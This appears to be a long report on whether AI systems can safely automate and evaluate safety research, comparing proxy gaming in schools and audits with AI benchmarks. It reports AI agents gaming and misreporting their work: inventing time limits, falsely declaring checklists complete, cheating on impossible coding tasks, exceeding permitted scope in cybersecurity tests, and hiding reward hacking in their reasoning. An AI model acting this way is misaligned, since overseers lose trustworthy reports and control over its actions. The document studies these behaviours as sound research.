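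Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter would reduce the reading, but the assessment would depend on that agent's judgement. Leaving the checking to AI worked poorly in at least one test. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomized study in which 103 teams assessed whether published research could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams assisted by AI 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. Newer models may well do better.

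The last of the five differences is that an AI system might make arguments no person can follow. It might base a safety case on a pattern learned from vast amounts of data, with no counterpart in human concepts. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands, but there is no such procedure for checking whether an honesty test on a small model is evidence about a larger one. Bowkis and colleagues give no existing example, so this is a forecast about much more capable systems.

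### When the error comes to light too late

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief and later corrected it. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They eventually gave up this idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues attribute such recoveries to iteration, in which researchers build on a hypothesis, find that it fails and revise it. They think this works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. AI developers may not get the chance to revise a wrong safety assessment, because they could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

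People are also poor at judging an adviser when nobody tells them the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. On the last question, the students answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser then argued against their answer. Among students who had been told the correct answer after each earlier question, the adviser persuaded 67% if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among students without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a significant difference. Safety researchers know far more about their subject than these students did about theirs, but they may get no feedback on the question that matters most.

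*Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay from early 2025, expressed a similar worry. A commenter objected that an AI system that produces convincing but wrong research doesn't work well, and so couldn't help to build anything dangerous. The author replied that developers can immediately test whether a change improves performance and discard the changes that don't, whereas long-term effects are harder to check. Capability research could then advance while safety research went wrong.

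The disagreement depends partly on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. If they do, developers can learn from mistakes made on the weaker ones. Bowkis and colleagues concede that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, but doubt that methods tested on those models will keep working beyond human level. Knowing that AI-written papers are unreliable, assessors could also give them less weight. This would slow progress but reduce overconfidence, provided the developer was willing to wait.

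### Norms, conscience and outside interests

People also have reasons to do their jobs well beyond scoring well on a measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores still meets the pupils every day and may care whether they can read. A scientist may want a treatment to work because a relative needs it. An auditor can lose a licence, and can resign. All of this limits how much the measure shapes people's behaviour, which may be part of why schools and laboratories do as well as they do with poor proxies. A model has no salary, family or reputation outside training to offset the pressure to score well. If outside interests keep the human cases tolerable, those cases are a poor guide to how the same proxy would affect a model.

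Professional norms can also require people to volunteer bad news. When asked, the agents that Greenblatt described admitted that their work was unfinished, but an engineer with a duty to disclose should report this without being asked.

The evidence for private conscience is thin. In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues assigned people and GPT-5 positions to argue for, some true and some false. The human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a smaller gap, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. People did worst, at 26%, when arguing for a falsehood they had rejected, and best, at 74%, when arguing for a truth they had rejected. A reluctance to say what they didn't believe could explain the first result, but it should have held them back in the second case too. Perhaps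 they just found it hard to invent good arguments for false claims, which would still protect listeners.

Training may still supply norms. The text that models learn from is full of professional ethics, and developers can reward candour. Outside interests, such as Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron, can also make people less honest. An AI auditor would have no fee of its own to protect, although the company selling its services would.

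## The case that AI is easier to correct than the human examples

Hanoi's rat bounty and Enron's accounts are well known because they went wrong. People who write about bad proxies collect failures, which show how a measure can mislead but not how often it does. Universities have rewarded publications for decades, during which researchers have also developed vaccines and detected gravitational waves. Companies pay their own auditors, yet investors rely on audited accounts every day and mostly come to no harm.

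These institutions often have a second check that doesn't depend on the proxy, and a description of the proxy alone leaves out how they catch its mistakes. A drug company may pick molecules by how tightly they bind to a protein, but it still has to test them on patients before it can sell them. An engineer who relies on a false result in physics ends up with a device that doesn't work. Enron's auditor approved its accounts, but the company still ran out of money.

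The objection is good, but the sample is also skewed in the other direction because it omits failures that nobody noticed. If an auditor passes weak accounts and the company then has a good year, no scandal follows. The famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often proxies fail in work where something later exposes mistakes, and they are a poor guide to work where mistakes stay hidden.

### Fields with a way to check

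In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could judge alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, well enough to let AI do it. He makes a positive case from the human record. The answer depends on how people judge the work. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number improved, such as a model's accuracy in predicting the next word. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they have to judge fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well run, whether an explanation fits the other data, or whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

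Carlsmith considers the record in normal science fairly strong, with clear progress and wide agreement among experts, and credits experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields that lack them seem to do worse, such as neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to living brains, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments. Carlsmith counts even a conceptual advance as huge as relativity as normal science, because physicists could check Einstein's mathematics and test the predictions.

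Much alignment research is also experimental. For instance, researchers have trained models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Carlsmith thinks this work is easier to test than biology, because researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal workings and run experiments at computer speed.

A good record over decades can still include many bad papers in any given year, though. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, over a third of published findings were false even when laboratories were careful. A developer deciding this month whether to deploy a system depends on this month's papers. Carlsmith also concedes that reviewers of human work usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to get things right. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one so consistent, but the same alibi would be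 weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent.

### Tests that nobody can run on an auditor

Testers can give a model the same case many times because it starts afresh each time, whereas a human auditor would remember the accounts. If a model approves a doctored set of accounts in one attempt out of a hundred, a single test would almost certainly miss this, but 300 runs would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Testers can also change only one detail, such as the client's name, to see whether it affects the result. To detect that a new version had halved an error rate from 4% to 2%, they would need roughly 1,100 runs of each version by the usual statistical standards, which would be a lot of work for human auditors but takes a modest amount of computing.

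Planted errors extend this to work that is harder to judge. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measuring whether AI assistance helps people who missed them at first to find them. Researchers could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Or they could train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it at difficulty 2, as evidence about how it would behave at difficulty 3, where nobody can mark the answers. All of this assumes the model isn't deliberately manipulating the tests. Planted errors also measure only how well people catch the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant.

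Greenblatt's essay describes a small repair of this sort. Telling Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly had little effect. Greenblatt then required the agent to complete a checklist before stopping and added a second agent to review its work, but the first agent cited time limits that didn't exist. Greenblatt next blocked it from stopping until it declared the checklist complete, and it sometimes did so falsely. After further patches the set-up mostly worked, though it made the work slower and more bloated. In the worst cases, Greenblatt's tailored measures fixed about 80% of one fault and 50% of another.

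One person managed this without access to the training process, which is encouraging. But Greenblatt also noticed that reviewer agents were worse at judging a project if the system doing it had already used periodic reviews to steer its work. Presumably the earlier reviews had shaped the work in ways that made later reviews a worse guide to its quality.

Developers can go further and retrain the model, which changes every copy. Professions change more slowly. For example, under registered reports, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result. That reform has to win over journals and researchers who may have built careers on the old methods. A model has no career or profession to protect, but the company selling it has commercial interests. Anthropic's published assessments described Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as well aligned, and Greenblatt suggests that commercial incentives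 might explain part of the gap between those descriptions and the agents' behaviour in use.

Retraining can also hide bad behaviour without stopping it. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, which hid the reward hacking without eliminating it. Comparisons between versions can also mislead. According to Greenblatt, agents misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that limit rises with each new model. A new version can therefore do better on last year's test and still cut corners on the harder work that people now give it.

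### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the best evidence that heavy optimization can produce sound work. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

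Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent, as a fraction of n, shrinks toward zero as n grows, so 3-SAT does not require 2^(cn) time for any fixed c > 0. An internal Claude model discovered the method. Both companies also published proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks that every step follows from the rules.

It is safe to reward a model for passing Lean's check, because whatever passes is a proof. The model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that Lean accepts, and searching longer makes it more likely to find a proof. The fake C compiler in Zhao and colleagues' experiment could pass by looking up stored answers, but a theorem about every possible n has no finite list of cases to memorize. When OpenAI announced a Lean-checked result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, Scientific American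 wrote that the certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

Lean certifies the theorem written in the file, which may not be the theorem people had in mind. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). AI models made that comparison for Anthropic. OpenAI's formal theorem differs from the one in its paper. The paper has an exponent proportional to n log log n / √(log n), while the Lean version has (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both exponents are vanishing fractions of n, so both theorems refute the hypothesis.

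People could check this quickly. A day after the announcement, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's formal statement expressed the intended result with the weaker bound. The formal proofs left another gap because they counted steps on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers used a model closer to an ordinary computer. In November, according to Novaknown, the independent researcher Carlos Toledo reported machine checks connecting the two, although some connecting steps remained in prose and Claude agents had written the formal part.

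Simpler proofs supported the result without depending on the wording of either Lean file. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within two days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another.

Lean therefore reduces the amount that people have to judge. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that, for ten other results OpenAI released, someone checking the translation has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Reading the statements still matters. Anyone could run the Lean check on the Navier–Stokes proof, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published result was narrower than OpenAI's announcement.

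A correct theorem can also be a poor proxy for something else that people want. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's 3-SAT method with the best bound is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. That version would not help a company that wanted a faster program for real puzzles, but this makes no difference to complexity theory, because the hypothesis concerns what happens as n grows without limit.

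Lean also does not test whether anyone can follow a proof. Mathematicians complained about the writing in the 712 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. Fortnow replies in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that people's early proofs are often messy too. He recalls that as a student he checked every step of a difficult manuscript and then could not explain the idea behind it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announces the refutation, calls the new manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Clarity was not rewarded here, but people could see that it was missing and start supplying it.

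Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* says that correctness on ten research problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Outside mathematics, somebody would first have to write the goal as a formal statement. Programmers can do this for some software, such as a routine that must always return a sorted list. Nobody knows how to do it for "these accounts give a fair picture of the company" or "this model is not scheming".

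### What companies have a reason to fix

Reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also make it harder for AI companies to make money. An agent that fakes its test results wastes the time of customers and the developer's engineers. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to put great effort into evaluation, including of work that is harder to judge, such as product design and cancer research, and expects some of the resulting methods to help with alignment. A profession may lack this incentive. Drilling pupils in test formats may raise a school's rating, but employers who later find that the pupils can't do mathematics have no direct way to make the school change.

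Carlsmith sees limits to this. A flawed safety assessment, unlike a spoiled training run, may leave no chance to try again. The improvements might also arrive only after systems are powerful enough for scheming to be a serious risk. Companies could also improve evaluation in biology or programming without making conceptual work easier to judge.

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the overselling, unfinished work and cheating described in the essay would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the agents, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. These forecasts are for tasks as hard for future agents as Greenblatt's were for the agents of the time. Greenblatt was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. The forecasts are one heavy user's judgements,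 and the year ends in April 2027.

For tasks that are very hard to check, Greenblatt thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist. On such tasks experts often disagree, no program can test the answer, and judging the work may be nearly as hard as doing it. Commercial pressure might not fix this, because a company could collect good training data only for the tasks that improve its models, or concentrate on measurable goals and make its agents extremely good at those. Either approach could automate much of AI development while leaving hard-to-check safety research little better than before. Methods that made good behaviour carry over from easy-to-check tasks to hard-to-check ones would help far more, and Greenblatt thinks they would probably solve most of the problem if the AI systems weren't scheming.

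## Schools and AI coding tests: do gains carry over?

People who hold the three views disagree first about how much of a measured gain is real. If most of a rise in scores reflects learning, or better code, even a rough proxy does limited harm. Schools have the longest record on this question. In many places pupils take one exam that has consequences for their school and another, in the same subject, that has none. Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for the second exam, so a gain that appears on both probably reflects learning. Zhao and colleagues used the same logic when they hid some of their tests from the coding agent.

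### Ways to raise a score

Daniel Koretz, a Harvard researcher who has studied inflated test scores since about 1990, compares a test to an opinion poll. A pollster questions a thousand people to learn about millions, and a teacher uses a test of perhaps forty questions to learn what students know from a year of mathematics. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that this sampling is not a serious problem when the stakes are low. High stakes give teachers a strong incentive to concentrate on the sampled material at the expense of the rest. A poll would fail in the same way if a candidate got the list of respondents and campaigned only to them.

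Suppose a geometry test always asks for the area of a rectangle and never of a circle. With better teaching, pupils understand area and can work out shapes they haven't practised. With reallocation, the teacher moves lessons from circles to rectangles. The pupils learn more about rectangles, but their scores overstate what they know about circles. Coaching teaches pupils to exploit the form of the question. If the diagram always has exactly two numbers, they can get the mark by multiplying them, but they will go wrong when a diagram has three.

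*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) sorts test preparation by whether the gains it produces are meaningful. More teaching and better teaching produce real gains, cheating produces none, and reallocation and coaching fall in between. For example, dropping circles from lessons to make time for tested topics does no damage if nobody who uses the score cares about circles. Aligning a test more closely with the curriculum doesn't prevent score inflation, because a test can contain only worthwhile questions and still leave out most of what matters. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) therefore warns policymakers not to rely on alignment alone.

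If a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, teachers also have a reason to favour pupils just below the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and an hour of extra help adds one point. Nine hours will take three pupils from 57 to 60, or one pupil from 30 to 39. The amount of learning is the same, but only the first choice raises the pass rate. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists this "triage" among the unintended effects of accountability, along with reallocation, coaching and cheating. It also lists effects that policymakers want, such as directing teachers' effort and signalling which goals are worth pursuing. A government that thinks schools neglect reading will welcome some reallocation towards it.

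### Paying for half of a job

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how rewarding the measurable part of a job can damage the rest of it. In a simplified version of their model, a teacher puts x units of effort into material that is on the test and y units into everything else. Effort becomes more tiring as it accumulates. One more unit of tested work adds x + ½y points of strain, and one more unit of untested work adds y + ½x. The teacher enjoys teaching and gets 6 points of satisfaction from each unit of either kind. The teacher keeps adding effort until the strain of the next unit equals its benefit.

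Without a bonus, this means x + ½y = 6 and y + ½x = 6, so the teacher puts 4 units into each. If the school adds a bonus of 3 points for each unit of tested work, the first equation becomes x + ½y = 9 and the second stays the same, so x = 8 and y = 2. Untested work halves because the extra tested work leaves the teacher more tired, even though the teacher enjoys untested work as much as before.

Whether pupils are better off depends on how the two kinds of learning combine. If they simply add up, the total has risen from 8 to 10, so the bonus helped, but total learning rose by only half as much as the test result. Sometimes one kind is of little use without the other, as a rule of algebra is to someone who can't tell when to apply it. Multiplying the two quantities roughly represents this, and the product is 16 both before and after the bonus. A bonus of 6 gives x = 12 and y = 0, which triples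 the original test result but reduces the product to zero.

Work on one task may also help with the other, as when children who read better find history easier. Suppose the costs are x − ½y and y − ½x, and each unit gives 2 points of satisfaction. The teacher again starts with 4 units of each, but a bonus of 3 now raises both.

| | Tested effort | Untested effort |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4 | 4 |
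| Bonus of 3, tasks compete | 8 | 2 |
| Bonus of 6, tasks compete | 12 | 0 |
| Bonus of 3, tasks help each other | 8 | 6 |

A bonus of 3 doubles tested effort whether the tasks compete or help each other. Someone who sees only the test results can't tell whether untested work fell by half or rose by half. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when tasks compete and the unmeasured one matters enough, an employer may do best to pay a flat salary. We can't tell from theory alone which case describes schools.

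### Checking one test against another

Koretz, Linn and colleagues made the first attempt to measure this in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991). When a large American school district replaced one commercial mathematics test with another, scores fell by about half a school year and took about four years to recover. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers had stopped preparing them for. These pupils scored about half a school year below their predecessors. The recovery seems to have come largely from teachers and pupils getting used to the new test.

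Kentucky is one of the most extreme cases. From 1992 the state used its own test to reward and punish schools. It had designed the test to measure much the same skills as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in every state and has no consequences for their schools. *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) puts the state gain at about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is enormous for two years. NAEP scores did improve in mathematics, but the state gains were about four times as large, so roughly a quarter of the gain carried over.

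In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) asked Kentucky teachers why scores in their schools had initially risen. The teachers reported broad changes to their teaching as well as focused test preparation, but they attributed the initial gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge.

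In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to finish high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. The state published the questions after each test, and the next year's questions were very similar. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state results with those from NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Perhaps a third of the gain carried over to NAEP. Reading improved about as much nationwide, so there is little reason to credit the Texas system for that part of the gain.

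The gap between black and white pupils also shrank a great deal on the state test, while on NAEP it was larger to begin with and widened slightly. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on test preparation. They also point out that the state test was too easy for some pupils, who couldn't score any higher, which would have narrowed the gap artificially.

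In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, Texas's NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain, although scores on the state test rose several times as much. Another team at the same institute, RAND, had recently praised the state's NAEP results. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the clash between the two reports, the later of which appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election. But the findings are compatible. The earlier team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, and Texas can have both good schools and inflated scores on the state test.

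Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of the three tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But schools' averages on the state mathematics test and the other mathematics test had a correlation of only 0.02. Among individual pupils the correlation was 0.46, so the state test measured something about a child. But parents could learn practically nothing from it about which of these schools taught mathematics well, which was one of the state's uses for it. Klein and colleagues warn that the 20 schools were not representative. With so few schools, a true correlation of up to about 0.45 could easily produce a result near zero, but even 0.45 would be far below the correlations among the other tests.

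The Chicago gains mentioned at the start of the report came from a policy that held back low-scoring pupils and put low-scoring schools on probation. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Brian Jacob found that mathematics and reading scores on the test that counted rose faster than they had before, and faster than in other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils didn't improve on a state test that carried no consequences. Jacob examined individual questions and attributed the gains largely to test-specific skills and to pupils trying harder. Teachers also spent less time on science and social studies, and placed more children in special education, where their scores often didn't count.

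In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach compared Chicago pupils who took tests after accountability began with earlier pupils who had similar previous scores and took the same tests when little was at stake. Pupils in the middle of the range did noticeably better under accountability. The weakest pupils, who had little chance of passing however much help they got, did no better in either subject, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. This is the pattern one would expect when schools are judged by how many pupils pass. The gains in the middle may have been real, so the distortion was in who received the teaching, and comparing average scores would have missed it.

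### How typical are the bad cases?

Kentucky, Texas and Chicago drew attention because their gains looked miraculous, so they are a poor sample. They are also among the few places researchers could study. Koretz told Cech that officials often refused when researchers asked to check whether a state's scores were inflated.

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) makes a much wider comparison, using two-year changes in reading and mathematics scores at grades four and eight between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years. On average, scores rose by 0.046 standard deviations on state tests and fell by 0.005 on NAEP. The difference of about 0.05 is far smaller than Kentucky's three-quarters of a standard deviation over the same length of time. It would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation if it continued for ten years, but states change their tests so often that a trend seldom lasts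 that long.

States that improved more on their own tests also tended to improve more on NAEP. The correlation was 0.45 to 0.58, or 0.74 to 0.83 after adjusting for the errors that arise when a state links one year's scores to the next. Even on the lower figures, state tests in these years were a fair guide to which states were improving, though they were a poor guide to whether the average state was improving at all.

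Scores on two tests can also differ for reasons other than inflation. State tests follow the state's own curriculum, so pupils may have learned material that NAEP doesn't cover, and Reardon and colleagues therefore describe the gap without calling it inflation. Pupils may also make less effort on a test that doesn't count, but that would lower NAEP scores every year, so it can't easily explain why the two tests diverge over time. *Source of Lake Wobegon* blames lax security and cheating by educators, and argues that the evidence against high stakes is thin, resting partly on the 1991 study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. This objection has some force against that study but less against the evidence from Kentucky, where teachers themselves named test preparation as the main cause.

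The strongest evidence of real improvement relies only on NAEP. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every American state to test pupils each year and penalise schools that missed their targets. Some states already had such systems, so the law changed little for them. Thomas Dee and Jacob compared these states with the rest in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP, which schools had no reason to teach to, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Eighth-graders also improved in mathematics, particularly low achievers, but fourth-grade reading didn't improve. Mathematics was also the exception in Texas, perhaps because children learn most of their mathematics at school and much of their reading elsewhere.

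### Bonuses in Kenya and India

States that adopt accountability differ in many other ways from states that don't. Two experiments avoided this problem by randomly choosing the schools where teachers could earn more for better results. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer ran one in rural Kenya (*Teacher Incentives*, 2010). Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman ran the other in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh (*Teacher Performance Pay*, 2011).

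| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 50 with prizes, 50 without | 200 with bonuses, 100 without |
| Reward | Prizes of 21% to 43% of a month's salary, for the school's average results | Bonuses averaging about 3% of a year's pay, for pupils' average improvement |
| Gain on the rewarded tests in the second year | About 0.14 standard deviations | 0.27 in mathematics, 0.17 in language |
| Gain elsewhere | None on a separate exam without prizes | 0.11 in science, 0.18 in social studies |
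| Teacher attendance | No change | No change |

The result in Kenya resembles coaching in almost every respect. Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time both before and during the programme, and they did not set more homework. They held more exam-preparation sessions outside normal hours, and more pupils took the exam because the formula gave a low mark to anyone who didn't. The schools' advantage disappeared when the prizes ended.

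In India, pupils improved in two subjects that carried no bonus for teachers. Teachers there didn't come to school more often either, but they reported setting more homework, giving extra classes and holding practice tests. The tests used to award bonuses included both textbook-style questions and unfamiliar ones that required understanding, and pupils improved on both. Muralidharan later reported, in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (2012), that children whose teachers could earn individual bonuses throughout all five years of primary school finished about half a standard deviation ahead in both mathematics and science, although science carried no bonus.

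The two trials used different checks: Kenya's second exam covered the same subjects in another form, while India's untested subjects were different ones that draw on reading and arithmetic. India's results fit the version of the two-task model in which the tasks help each other. They also suggest that the choice of questions matters, since teachers can't coach pupils on questions whose form they can't predict. But with only two trials, in countries that differ in many other ways, we can't tell which feature made the difference. The trials do rule out the general claim that rewarding test scores always sacrifices whatever the tests leave out.

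### Code that passes and code that people would use

SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding agents, measures how many of 500 real bugs from public software projects an agent fixes. A fix counts if it passes the project's automated tests. In practice, a project's maintainers review each proposed change, or pull request, and decide whether to merge it into the software. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each change.

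Maintainers can be strict, so METR also gave them 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR divides every result by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the automated score was on average 24 percentage points higher than the share of changes maintainers would merge, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

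Some of the rejections were about style or a project's conventions. Others were for changes that broke other code or failed to fix the fault. A change that passes the tests without fixing the fault is the closest case here to a pupil who has learned to multiply the two numbers in the diagram. A change that works but is hard to read is closer to reallocation, since maintainers want readable code and the tests don't check for it.

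The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a change after hearing the maintainers' comments. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The comparison also favored the agents in one way, because the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and newer models have replaced it several times since.

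An earlier METR study from 2025 used much larger tasks, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Its agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but METR's reviewers judged that none of its work was ready to merge. This suggests that the gap widens as tasks grow, though one model on 18 tasks is weak evidence. A wider gap would make sense, because a large change can go wrong in more ways that a fixed set of tests won't catch.

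Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers usually write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this error by having maintainers review changes that had failed the tests, and found it on only one of 27 faults. In these projects, at least, when the tests are wrong, it is mostly because they pass changes that they should reject.

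Koretz and Barron compared the gain on one test with the gain on another, whereas METR's main result, the 24 points, is a difference in level. Such a difference could exist from the start, even if nobody had trained a model towards the tests. METR's estimate of progress over time is a closer parallel to the school studies. Across the five models, scores from the automated tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than scores from maintainers (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

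Progress from model to model was uneven too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing changes did not work. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. So there is good evidence that the tests overstated how useful the agents were, but only weak evidence that the overstatement was growing. The agents improved on both the tests and the maintainers' judgment, so their results look more like Texas's in mathematics than Kentucky's in reading.

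### What an agent does when it can't succeed

A pupil who can't answer a question usually leaves it blank or guesses, but a coding agent often has other options. The US standards agency, NIST, collected examples in late 2025, including the altered tests and leaked repairs that Gui describes. The company Scale AI also caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked the website that hosted many of the answers, performance dropped by about 15%. On a companion page, NIST calls using such leaked material "solution contamination".

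Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating by changing tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Developers now run similar tests and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Bowkis and colleagues cite two system cards from 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples.

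These rates describe what the models do when they are stuck, which may not happen often. If one in twenty of an agent's tasks were impossible and it cheated on 45% of those, it would cheat on about 2% of all its tasks. But those tasks would be marked as passes. Agents are also most likely to get stuck on the hardest tasks, which tend to be the ones where people most want to know whether the agent succeeded.

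AI models also cheat outside programming. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model went beyond the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. An AI monitor read the records and probably missed some cases, so the institute treats its rates as minimum estimates. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five frontier models cheated, and when the testers asked them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

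Models can differ widely on the same task. In one small experiment, a programmer showed four models the instructions for a spam filter and the messages used to test it, and asked them to add fresh examples to the instructions. Copying the test messages would raise the filter's score without making it better at catching spam. In 20 runs each, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a test message, although Sonnet's examples followed similar templates. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied some in 11 runs and Qwen3-coder in 15. Developers all train models on scores, so training on scores alone can't explain these differences. One task is also too little to show how the models compare in general.

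A low cheating rate doesn't show that the work is good. Most of the changes METR's maintainers rejected involved no cheating in this sense. An agent that never touches the tests can still write code that passes them but is useless to the project, just as the teachers in Kentucky could inflate scores without breaking a rule.

### Who takes the test

Schools differ from AI coding tests mainly in that a teacher stands between the test and the pupil. Rewards change what the teacher does, lessons change the pupil, and the pupil, who gets no bonus, then takes the test. Much of the reward's effect is lost before it reaches the pupil. In Kenya, teachers changed their timetables for two years, but their pupils were much the same afterwards. Unless teachers alter the answer sheets, as some have done, they can raise scores only by changing what pupils are able to write down.

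Training adjusts the same parameters that produce the model's answers outside training. A model rewarded for exploiting tests might learn only a narrow trick, like a child who learns to answer one kind of question by multiplying the two numbers in a diagram, or it might become more inclined to look for exploits in general. The school studies don't show which is more likely, because they measured what pupils knew, not whether pupils had become more willing to cut corners.

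The company that decides what a model practises is the better counterpart to the teacher. It can reallocate by filling training with short coding problems because they are easy to score, and it can coach by using problems in the format of a well-known benchmark. Like a teacher, it has reason to do both, because customers and investors read the scores. Evidence from schools is directly useful for these decisions, including the finding from India that practice on well-chosen tasks can improve work that nobody rewarded.

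## Science: can bad findings spread among honest researchers?

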